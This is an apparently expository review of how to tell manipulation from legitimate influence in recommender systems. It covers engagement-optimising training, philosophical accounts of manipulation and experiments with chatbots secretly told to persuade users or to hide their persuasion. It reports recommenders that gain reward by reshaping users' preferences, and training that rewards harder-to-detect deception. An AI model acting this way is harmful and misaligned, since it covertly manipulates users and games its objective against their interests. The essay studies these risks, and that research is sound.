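# Formal criteria for telling legitimate influence from manipulation in recommender systems

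## Why every recommendation influences its user, and what a criterion must do

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show each person from far more than anyone could look at. It might choose the next video, the top of a news feed or the hotels on the first page of a travel site. The system follows a rule, called the policy, that takes what it has recorded about a user and returns the items to show. What people see affects what they come to like, believe and feel, and critics of recommenders have long charged that some of this influence is manipulation. Anyone who wants to measure manipulation, forbid it or train systems to avoid it has to say which influence counts as manipulation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful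 manipulation from legitimate influence.

### How engineers train a recommender

The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out its parts for media feeds. The state is the system's record of the user, mostly recent behaviour: clicks in each category of content over the last hour, say, or the last day. An action is an item, or a bundle of items, to show. After each action the system receives a reward, and the reward is normally some form of engagement, meaning observable responses such as clicks and likes. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. Finally, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count beside immediate ones. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected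 value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

where r₀ is the reward for the present step. This sum is the training objective, and the number of steps in it is the horizon. A system with a horizon of one is myopic.

In practice the reward usually covers more than clicks. At Pinterest, *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) computes it as a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of each action a user might take on an item, such as saving or hiding it. The social network X scores posts similarly. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026), X's 2023 code multiplied the predicted probability of a reply by 13.5, of a repost by 1.0 and of a like by 0.5, and added up the results. A post with a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like would get 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.32 from those two terms, mostly from the reply. The code X released in January 2026 still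 added up weighted probabilities, but the weights it published that August reduced the reply's to 5.0. Li and Gao observe that although predicting a response is a forecasting task, the platform sets its weight by judging what the response is worth.

The system does not represent the user state, meaning the preferences, beliefs and moods that determine how a person responds. It has only the traces of past behavior. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender represents them as being in the same state, although Alice is more likely to open the next article on federal politics. Because the reward counts only responses, a change in the user state does not in itself raise or lower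 the reward. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, conclude that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still perform well by the usual metrics, as long as the user stayed engaged.

How much a system can gain from such changes depends on its horizon, or how far ahead it optimises. Traditional recommenders are myopic. They predict the immediate response to each candidate and show the items with the highest scores. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for maximising reward over a sequence of actions, lengthens the horizon. Ben Ayed and colleagues extended it to a whole session by training their policy against a simulator built from an existing one-step model. In a live test on a video platform, the new policy raised the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%,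 which helps explain why companies are interested.

A longer horizon can encourage some kinds of influence and discourage others. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) distinguish three effects in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so they are out of reach during training with a short horizon. Other kinds are possible early but reduce engagement before increasing it, so they are worthwhile only over a longer horizon. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but erodes the user's trust, so a myopic system will serve it, while a system with a longer horizon may learn not to. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

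Myopia is also hard to guarantee. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve either by predicting users better or by changing them into people who are easier to predict. A myopic learner normally behaves as if only the first were possible. But when Krueger and colleagues trained simulated recommenders in a population, with an outer process that periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further. The drift increased, even though the reward was unchanged, because the outer process selected on results over a longer period.

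### Why no recommender is neutral

Any ordering of items puts something first, and people look at what comes first, so every ordering influences what they see. The best evidence that position itself draws attention, rather than the merit of top-ranked items, comes from a field experiment at the travel site Expedia that varied the ranking. *The Power of Rankings* analyzed the experiment and found that rankings affected which hotels people looked at, though not which they bought once they had looked.

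Even a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, favours some content, such as posts from people who post often. A random feed favours whatever is plentiful. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feeds to chronological ones. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. How much such differences in exposure change the user state has to be measured. The change may sometimes be very small, but the designer can't be sure under any setting that it is zero. Carroll and colleagues framed this in 2022 as a matter of responsibility, because choosing a recommender implicitly means choosing an influence on its users.

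Few people would want a recommender that had no influence on them, even if one were possible. A news recommender that left its readers' beliefs unchanged would have failed to inform them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions systems that choose the order of maths exercises so that students learn faster. Such a system is designed to have an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. Keeping people's preferences fixed is not neutral either. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change its users from one with an incentive to keep them as they are, because the second would work against changes that come from good arguments or new evidence.

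Some defenders of nudges, the small design choices that steer people without forcing them, argue that choosing how to steer people cannot be manipulative, because some steering is unavoidable. A surgeon describing an operation has to give either the survival rate or the death rate first, and some evidence suggests that patients accept a 90% chance of survival more readily than a 10% chance of death. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. Applied to feeds, the argument would be that some post has to come first, so nobody can object to the choice of post.

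The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) responds with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and cannot avoid bumping into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones was bound to bump someone, but that plainly does not excuse what he did. Similarly, the cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, but that food does not have to be the cake.

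This seems to fully answer the claim that inevitability is an excuse, but it leaves open what was wrong with the shove. Jones shoved his rival on purpose, he stood to gain by it, and the rival would otherwise have stayed on the train. When a person does the shoving, these features usually occur together. In a recommender, some can be present without the others, since a training process may reward changes in users that no designer planned, and a policy may change its users a great deal without gaining anything by it. Much of the disagreement over criteria is about which of these features matters in such cases.

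### Two questions and three demands

The encyclopedia entry separates two questions. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong, and what makes it wrong when it is. An answer to one limits the answers to the other. If someone defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and adds that manipulation is always wrong, then it is never legitimate to influence people through charm, music or the placement of salad in a cafeteria, which hardly anyone believes. In the debate about recommenders, "manipulation" generally means illegitimate influence, so the word already includes part of the evaluation. The remaining dispute is about identification, specifically which feature of the influence makes it illegitimate. Whether a good enough outcome could ever outweigh that feature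 is a separate question.

A useful criterion for recommenders must meet three demands. First, it must give the right verdict in clear cases. A subliminal message would be manipulation if it worked as well as popular legend has it. Most people also consider guilt trips and nagging manipulative, even though the target notices them, so a test for hidden influence alone would miss them. The criterion should not classify the maths exercises as manipulation. A good theory may revise a few ordinary verdicts, according to the encyclopedia entry, but one that revises many is probably describing something other than manipulation.

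The criterion must also rest on quantities that somebody can measure. The user's state is hidden, and asking users about it has limits. Carroll and colleagues (2023) noted that users may misunderstand the system and that the question itself may prompt a yes. Much of the recommender is hidden too, even on X, which is more open than other platforms. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's published code backwards from the user's timeline and found 13 places where it depends on models, services, lists or settings that the company has not released. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. For now, if a criterion requires knowledge of the trained model, mostly only the platforms themselves can apply it.

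The requirement most specific to machine learning is that a criterion's verdicts stay correct when a learner optimises against them. By Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once it becomes a target. If engineers penalise posts that contain angry words, training may settle on posts that enrage people without using those words. Bengio and colleagues report a related problem in chatbots, where training a model to give true outputs can instead reward deceptions that are harder to detect. Their evidence is not about feeds, but the mechanism requires only a learner and an imperfect detector. An auditor can still use a test that fails this requirement, as long as nobody trains against it, but the test cannot serve as a training objective.

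### A three-day example

A toy example makes the criteria easier to compare. Each day for three days, a recommender shows one user either a mixed feed or an outrage feed. The user is either balanced or hooked, and the number of clicks each day depends on both the feed and the user's state.

| | Mixed feed | Outrage feed |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced user | 5 clicks | 3 clicks |
| Hooked user | 2 clicks | 9 clicks |

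The user starts out balanced. One day of outrage makes a balanced user hooked from the next day on, permanently.

If the recommender always shows the mixed feed, it earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 clicks. If it always shows outrage, it earns 3 on the first day, while the user is still balanced, and 9 on each of the other two, for a total of 21. No other sequence does better (the runner-up, one mixed day and then two of outrage, earns 17). With a three-day horizon, training therefore favours outrage from the start. With a one-day horizon, the mixed feed wins by 5 clicks to 3, and it wins again each day because the user stays balanced. With discounting, outrage still comes out ahead over three days whenever γ is above about 0.37.

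However, myopia protects only a balanced user. If the user is already hooked, the same one-day recommender will choose outrage every day, because it gets 9 clicks rather than 2. The result would be the same if the system happened to show a balanced user outrage for a single day while trying things out.

The example exaggerates a real concern. In a randomised experiment on Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that ranking by engagement amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, compared with a chronological feed, and that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. The example also makes the strong assumption that a hooked user stays hooked permanently. The table counts only clicks, so judging whether it is bad to be hooked requires a standard from outside the table.

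There are four rival criteria for whether the outrage feed manipulates this user. Philosophers have mostly focused on how the influence works, and count it as manipulation when it bypasses or misuses the user's reason. Under a criterion from the study of incentives, the feed manipulates her if its training objective makes changing her a way to earn more reward, as it does here over three days. Under the criterion of intent, the recommender manipulates her only if it shows outrage in order to hook her, rather than hooking her as a side effect. The last criterion compares the preferences she ends up with to those she would have developed without the recommender.

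## Manipulation as influence that bypasses or misuses reason

A doctor who wants her patient to take a drug can explain what it does and let him weigh the benefits against the side effects, or she can make it plain that she will be upset if he refuses. He may take the drug either way, and it may do him the same good. The example comes from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, whose 1986 account of manipulation the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in the March 2026 revision of its entry. Many philosophers would distinguish the two approaches by how each leads to the patient's decision. The explanation gives him reasons that he can reject if he notices they are bad, whereas the doctor's displeasure pushes him towards the drug whether or not it is any good.

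Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses or misuses reason has several advantages. It explains why people still argue about whether a nudge is manipulative after agreeing that it helps. It may also explain why manipulation feels like a violation, since the manipulator operates the victim instead of reasoning with her. For recommenders, another advantage is that the definition doesn't limit how much a system may influence people. A feed could legitimately reverse a user's political views, provided it did so by showing her evidence. The maths exercises also count as legitimate, because they work through the student's own understanding.

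It is difficult to say what it means to bypass or corrupt someone's reason. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) uses the name "Bypass or Subvert View" for the general idea that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. He considers it the closest thing to a dominant view in the literature and argues that it is false. He uses "rational capacities" to mean the abilities to check beliefs for consistency, weigh options against one's values, revise both in response to new information, and act on the result.

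### Bypassing deliberation

On the most literal version of this view, manipulation produces behaviour without involving deliberation at all. The standard example is the subliminal message as popularly imagined, but philosophers have invented purer ones. In an example from Alfred Mele, retold by Gorin, a dean wants an academic called Beth to work harder and hires psychologists, who bypass her reasoning and brainwash her into having a hard worker's values.

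Hardly any influence in ordinary life bypasses reason. A guilt trip about worried parents works only on someone who can understand that her parents will worry, and flattery works only on someone who understands the compliment. Gorin gives the example of a candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at rallies to win over religious conservatives. The candidate needs his audience to reason, because they have to infer from the quotations that he is one of them.

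One response is to count every non-rational influence as manipulation. Besides charm and music, this would include some further examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: graphic warnings about smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule, and dressing up for an interview. A defender could reply that emotion is often a good response to reasons, so a warning that makes someone fear cancer has not bypassed her reason. But the defender would then have to say which emotional appeals are legitimate, which is very nearly the question the account was supposed to answer.

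A recommender with no beliefs about its user could satisfy the literal version of the test, which concerns only what happens inside the user. The nearest real case may be the experiment that opens Sunstein's 2025 book *Manipulation*. For a week in 2012, Facebook's data scientists removed some of either the positive or the negative posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. People who saw fewer posts of one kind also wrote fewer of that kind. If moods pass from screen to reader without any thought in between, a feed can bypass deliberation in roughly the literal sense. The experiment cannot show that they do, because it measured what people wrote, and someone who reads gloomier news from her friends may have good reason to be gloomier.

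### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The person influenced is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. The companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people decide.

Framing effects, like the one the surgeon could use, fit this account well. Gorin's Dr Rasmussin truthfully gives a ninety-year-old patient the death rate for a treatment because he knows that the survival rate would have made her insist on it. She never suspects that the wording determined her choice. Adverts timed to a user's mood also fit. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) recounts Susser and colleagues' discussion of a leaked Facebook document, according to which the company could tell from young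 people's posts and activity when they felt "stressed" or "useless". A teenager who got an advert at such a moment would not see the reason for its timing.

The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the account of manipulation as hidden influence, but gives what is probably the best argument for it in *(Online) Manipulation*. Persuasion and coercion both seem to work in the open. A mugger's threat, for example, achieves nothing unless the victim understands it. If manipulation also worked in the open, it would be hard to distinguish from persuasion or coercion. A target who saw what was going on and went along willingly would seem to have no complaint, and one who went along unwillingly would seem to be a victim of coercion. On this argument, secrecy distinguishes manipulation from both.

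Guilt trips and nagging can manipulate people without being hidden. Klenk borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear. Janice may see exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. Peer pressure is equally obvious. Some philosophers have replied that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone isn't hiding that he wants one.

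The same difficulty arises online. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, wonder whether internet users are still unaware of what Netflix's autoplay and Facebook's news feed do to them. In defence of the hidden-influence account, they suggest that a person may know in general that a feed manipulates her but lose sight of it while scrolling. That seems psychologically right. But suppose a platform printed "we chose these posts to keep you here" above every feed, and users read the label, kept it in mind and behaved as before. On the hidden-influence account, the feed would no longer be manipulative, even though the posts and their effects were the same.

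Hidden influence is not always manipulation, either. Klenk's example is a nurse whose help during an operation the patient never notices. Nearly every recommender is hidden in this weak sense, including the one that picks maths exercises, because users cannot see why it ranked one item above another. A system without beliefs therefore meets the secrecy condition easily, and researchers can test whether its users notice anything. Telling manipulation from legitimate influence must then depend mostly on the condition about exploiting weaknesses, and applying that condition requires a standard of sound decision-making.

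Susser and colleagues consider hidden influence serious because they think it undermines autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. If they are right, anyone who blames a platform for a loss of autonomy needs evidence of that loss, not just evidence of manipulation.

### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from varied cases. A swindler poses as a policeman, Iago works on Othello, and Satan tempts Christ to break his fast. In a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. Noggle proposes that in each case somebody tries to lead somebody else astray. A manipulator has three levers, belief, desire and emotion, and each has ideal settings. A person's beliefs should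 be true, and she should attend to the ones that bear on her situation. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the facts and draw her attention to what matters most. On this account, manipulating someone means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

This account's great strength for analyzing feeds is that it covers manipulation through true statements. Noggle imagines Jack and Jill deciding whose family to visit for the holidays while Jill is anxious about possible layoffs at work. Jack brings up the layoffs. Jill already knows about them and they have nothing to do with the holidays, but she is easier to bully when she is anxious. A feed made up entirely of accurate reports could work the same way, by drawing much more attention to one subject than it deserves.

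In *Manipulative Actions*, the ideals are the manipulator's own, so he manipulates when he tries to produce states that he himself considers less than ideal. This keeps manipulation parallel to lying, since someone who passes on a falsehood he believes is not a liar. It also means the theory doesn't have to settle which emotions are really appropriate. Noggle admits that nobody has a procedure for that, and that reasonable people disagree about whether an occasion calls for anger or only annoyance.

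As it stands, this account implies that recommenders cannot manipulate, because a system that has no view about how angry its user should be cannot try to make her angrier than that. Some philosophers, including Jason Hanna, use objective standards instead, and a recommender could push a user's anger past what the facts warrant. But someone would then have to decide how much anger each of millions of political posts warrants, and people on opposite sides will not agree. Another fix would be to use the engineers' standards. A team that thought its users' anger was excessive and released the feed anyway would then be guilty of manipulation, but a team that never considered whether the anger was excessive would not.

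Some human cases are also hard to explain on this view. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a horrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. This looks like manipulation, but Carola's alarm is appropriate and she need not believe anything false. In another of Klenk's cases, a politician makes sexist remarks so that his opponents will get angry in public and put off undecided voters. He exploits their anger even though it is a reasonable response to the remarks.

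### Pressure

Mark's threat to Carola and the doctor's displeasure in the opening example both apply pressure by attaching a penalty to refusal. Several philosophers have placed manipulation on a scale of pressure, above rational persuasion, which exerts none, and below coercion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say coercion starts when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a person to resist. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure fit this scale, but framing effects and Iago's insinuations do not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most supporters of the idea claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

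In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed something close to the view that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This view does not explain what the two have in common, so it is hard to use it to judge a new technique that resembles neither. Noggle's 2025 book explains the link with a "Mistake Account", on which both trickery and pressure induce mistakes. Trickery leaves the target with a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets her to act against her own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. For example, a parent worn down by nagging buys the phone while still thinking that he shouldn't. It is less clear that Carola makes any mistake, since eating a bad lunch to stop her husband hurting himself may be what she judges best.

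Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, prefers not to define manipulation. He treats it as a cluster of features, such as exploiting the target's vulnerabilities and lacking transparency, that an influence can have to varying degrees. Engineers could use such an account, because penalties in a training objective are already a matter of degree. But they would have to decide how much weight to give each feature, which Cohen does not specify.

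A system without beliefs can exert pressure in the ordinary sense, since pressure consists of burdens placed on the target. An app that sends repeated reminders is nagging, whatever its internal states. Kligman and Culver would disagree, because their definition requires the pressure to be deliberate. A ranking has fewer ways to exert pressure, since a post near the top of a feed threatens nobody. But it can tempt people, and Noggle's account covers temptation as a desire out of line with what the person thinks she has most reason to do.

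### Good arguments as levers

All of these accounts look for a fault in the target's reasoning or something she stands to lose. Gorin's most interesting cases have neither. In one, Candidate Green runs for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She cannot win on that issue, so she asks polling experts what voters care about, adopts the popular position on everything else, argues for it persuasively and gets elected. She then aggressively pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular positions were also the correct ones. Her voters recognised good reasons and acted on them, but he still thinks she manipulated them.

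In a companion case, someone plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. To build trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice and making true, easily checked claims. Then he has to leave the country, and he never tells the lie. If the friend later read his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been using good arguments to manipulate her all along.

Gorin reaches these cases by rejecting other accounts of what it is to subvert someone's reason. One account is that the manipulator puts her into a state, such as panic, in which she cannot think properly. Dr Rasmussin, however, used a bias his patient already had. Another is that the manipulator stops her reason from serving her own ends. Against this, Gorin imagines a man who stands to inherit from his cousin. The cousin believes that life without God is not worth living, so the man talks him out of his faith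 with the most powerful arguments he can find, hoping he will kill himself, and he does. The cousin reasoned well by his own lights. A critic might still say that his reason failed him because it did not lead him to what he really had reason to do. But Green's voters did what they really had reason to do, so Gorin concludes that the manipulation cannot lie in any failure of theirs.

It is unclear how much the Green example shows, because she concealed her campaign's purpose, and a defender of the hidden-influence account could say that this was all she did wrong. For a cleaner test, suppose a recommender finds that a user clicks on careful, well-sourced reporting and shows it to her for that reason alone. It would switch to rumours if she clicked on those more. Many people would hesitate to call this manipulation, which suggests that Green's concealment matters more than Gorin allows.

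Even so, his cases are a problem for anyone who hopes to detect manipulation by studying its targets. An auditor who examined only the voters' thinking would find nothing wrong with Green's campaign. To find the manipulation, the auditor would have to look at how she chose what to say. The same is true of a recommender that maximizes clicks over a long horizon and holds back clickbait now to get more clicks later. For weeks, its users may see exactly what they would see from a system designed to keep them well informed.

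### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that aims at some result through means the influencer did not choose in order to reveal reasons to the target. Green fits this definition, because Green argues well only to win elections. A picture or a display of emotion can also reveal reasons, if it makes a person more likely to do what she has reason to do because she recognises those reasons. To avoid manipulating, the influencer need not care about the target's welfare. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine manipulates nobody, even if all he wants is sales.

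Something can "aim" in this sense without having a mind. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of locking customers in, and Klenk thinks this is enough, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. One of his main examples is YouTube's "watch next" recommender, which has the function of keeping people watching and does not pick videos based on whether they give the viewer any reason to watch. So a recommender without beliefs can count as manipulative on this account, and is close to the standard case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other ways of dealing with these systems, such as saying that they manipulate only in a looser sense or blaming designers who took too little care. There are also attempts to define intention formally so that a machine could have it.

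The worry about indifference is that it catches everything. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk turned an earlier form of the idea into two conditions, and an influencer manipulates if she fails either of them:

- If her method had not revealed reasons to the target, she would have chosen a different one.
- If she had chosen a given method, it would have revealed reasons to the target.

He remarks that conditions of this kind lend themselves to causal modelling, in which researchers estimate what would have happened had something been different. That makes this version the closest to something an engineer could compute. Suppose a recommender ranks by predicted clicks and has put an excellent article first. If the article had revealed no reasons but its predicted clicks had stayed the same, the recommender would still have shown it. By this condition the recommender manipulates, and the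 same argument applies to every item it shows. But perhaps the article got its clicks because readers could see good reasons to read it. Without those reasons it would have lost the clicks too, and the recommender would have chosen something else. The verdict depends on whether the analyst holds the predicted clicks fixed, which the condition does not specify.

The second condition has its own problem. Klenk added it to handle an imaginary target, Mr Spock, who can be influenced only by written proofs. Klenk thinks it should be possible to manipulate even Spock. But any proof would reveal reasons to him, so the influencer meets both conditions whatever her aim, and her influence still doesn't count as manipulation.

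Klenk acknowledges that the account needs work, and lists among the open problems how to avoid classing generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly. Recommenders already raise this problem, because a recipe site that ranks its soups by predicted clicks is as indifferent to reasons as any outrage feed. One could accept that both manipulate and hold that the recipe site's manipulation hardly matters. The criterion would then be an objection to training on engagement as such, which some critics would welcome, but it could not be used to identify which engagement-trained feeds to worry about.

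### Whether users would stand by their desires

A related test is whether the person would endorse a desire on reflection, however it came about. Brown takes the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. People have first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires about which desires to have and act on. An unwilling addict wants the cigarette but also wants not to want it. Brown argues that being one's authentic self partly means aligning these two kinds of desire, and that current recommenders hinder this.

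His best evidence that people do not endorse some of their screen time is an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set screen-time limits on their phones that they could not easily override. With no incentive to do so, 78% of participants set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Over twelve weeks the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who set such limits presumably do not endorse the screen time they would otherwise have had.

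A recommender cannot learn any of this from clicks and watch time, just as it could not learn from clicks why Alice and Bob had opened the same articles. Brown imagines stopping at a video for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it or hate-watched it, or he may not have watched it at all because his spouse was talking to him. He concludes that recommenders that rely on such signals set people against their own second-order desires "by design". This conclusion is slightly stronger than his argument supports. The argument shows that such a system cannot aim at what users endorse, but the system could still often recommend it by luck.

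Endorsement has an advantage as a test of manipulation because it requires nothing of the recommender, so it applies whether or not the recommender has beliefs. But it seems to track something other than manipulation. A bakery window can leave a dieter with a desire she disowns, even though the baker has not manipulated her. Gorin describes a severely depressed patient whose doctor uses a framing effect to help her make a decision that fits her own considered judgement. She would endorse the result, but Gorin still counts it as manipulation, though not as wrong.

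Whether people endorse an influence can also depend on when they are asked. After the brainwashing, Beth would presumably stand by her new devotion to work, since the psychologists removed the values that would have made her object. A feed that changed its users' second-order desires along with the rest would pass the test in the same way. Asking people beforehand avoids this problem but makes welcome discoveries look suspect. Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. She probably would not have asked for any of these recommendations in advance.

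Brown counts her story in the feeds' favour, because he sees self-understanding as part of authenticity too. He also warns of what can go wrong, using an invented user, Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills up with posts for conservative Muslim women. The recommender chose them based on her neighbourhood, but she concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and limits contact with her conservative relatives. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their recommendations and ask users what they would like to see. He concedes that many users have so far seen little point in the controls that platforms give them.

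### The outrage feed

The click table in the three-day example doesn't show how the outrage hooked the user, which is what matters for most of these accounts. The same clicks could come about in two ways. In one, the posts accurately report a real scandal in her city, she is rightly angry, and she spends the next two days following the story. In the other, the posts are misleading clips that make her political opponents look monstrous, and she keeps coming back even though she thinks it is a waste of her time.

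If manipulation has to bypass deliberation altogether, neither feed manipulates her, because she read the posts and thought about them. Both are hidden influence if she could not easily have found out what a day of outrage would do to her, and the scandal could be excluded only by requiring that manipulation exploit a weakness. Neither feed puts much pressure on her. On Noggle's original account neither is manipulation, since the recommender has no standards of its own to violate. If the standards are objective, the clips are manipulation and the scandal is not, which is probably what most people would say. The Mistake Account should give the same result, because with the clips she acts against her better judgement.

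Under Klenk's account, the verdict is the same for both stories and for the mixed feed that the one-day recommender shows her, because that system also ranks only by clicks. The endorsement test distinguishes the stories as long as she still disapproves of her habit. If being hooked includes coming to believe that her anger at the monsters is righteous, she will endorse on the third day what she would have rejected on the first.

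The versions that separate the scandal from the clips all depend on facts missing from the table, such as whether the posts are accurate, whether her anger fits them, and what she thinks of her own clicking. A recommender that learns from clicks alone does equally well in both stories, so its training would not lead it to recommend the scandal over the clips.

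## Measuring whether reason was bypassed, and training against it

An engineer could make the recommender rank the scandal above the clips by adding a penalty to its reward for recommendations that work by bypassing or misusing the user's reason. Setting the penalty would first require a way to measure this. Users might report what they noticed, or readers and language models might look for manipulative techniques in the text. Most of the recent experiments use chatbots, which researchers can build themselves and instruct to manipulate, so the results need some adapting before they apply to feeds.

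### What people notice

The simplest test for hidden influence is to ask people whether they noticed any. This question can prompt a yes from users who may misunderstand the system. Researchers can correct for this by asking a control group the same question, or by asking for details that a guesser would get wrong. The question can also miss influence altogether. Carroll and colleagues point out that even a model's designers may not fully understand it, so it could use a strategy that nobody knows to ask about.

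In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no steering.

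| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The search page had the lowest detection score, but it also had no clear effect on choices, given that 20% of people would pick a sponsored book by chance. A low score can mean that the influence was well hidden or that there was hardly any, so it can't be interpreted without a measure of the effect.

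The labelled version is close to the feed imagined earlier, where users were told that posts had been chosen to keep them there. The labels roughly doubled detection, but the fall in sponsored choices was too small to be statistically significant. This seems to count against the view that manipulation has to be hidden, since on that view the labels should have removed much of it. A defender of the view could reply that many participants seem to have ignored the labels, because the average detection score was only 35.1% even with them.

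Another measure is people's lack of understanding of a system, which Carroll and colleagues suggest as a proxy for covertness. A system has less room to act covertly if people can predict what it will do. Researchers who study explanations of AI models already test whether an explanation improves people's predictions. The proxy looks weak for feeds, though. The maths exercises would count as covert, and a user may correctly predict that tomorrow's feed will be full of outrage without knowing how it will affect her.

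### Covert and open persuasion compared

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people that comes close to testing whether influence is most dangerous when people don't notice it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to an AI assistant. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used the ordinary assistant, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

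Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, these effects would have shifted about 1% and 21% of votes, though the covert effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chat on whether it was trying to persuade them, but rated the covert assistant only 0.13 higher than the ordinary one. An auditor who took low detectability as the sign of danger would have flagged the covert assistant, even though it had the smaller effect on opinion.

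However, the two treatments differed in much more than secrecy. The covert assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. The rarity of covert arguments explains only part of the gap between the two effects, because the estimated effect on people who received one was still 0.068. Timing may explain some of the rest, since the open chat came immediately before the final questions.

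Salvi and colleagues isolated the effect of secrecy better by keeping the task and models the same and adding an instruction to conceal the persuasion. Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, which halved the effect above chance. Concealment seems to reduce influence, probably because the strongest techniques are also the easiest to spot. But even with concealment, people chose a sponsored book twice as often as expected by chance.

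So whether an influence is covert is a poor guide to how much it will move people. Covertness may still affect whether the influence is fair, because someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing with her can argue back or leave. Velez and colleagues argue that a company's persuasion has to be open to be strong, and that open persuasion drives users away and attracts regulators. Even the restrained, covert persuasion they tested made people slightly less willing to keep using the assistant.

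I would be more cautious about applying this reassurance to feeds.

### Whether a choice survives disclosure

Researchers can also run the endorsement test as an experiment. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their chosen book or take a dollar instead, then told them which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. Between 30% and 39% kept the book the first time. After the disclosure, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in each version where the chatbot had tried to persuade participants, so most of those who had wanted their book still did.

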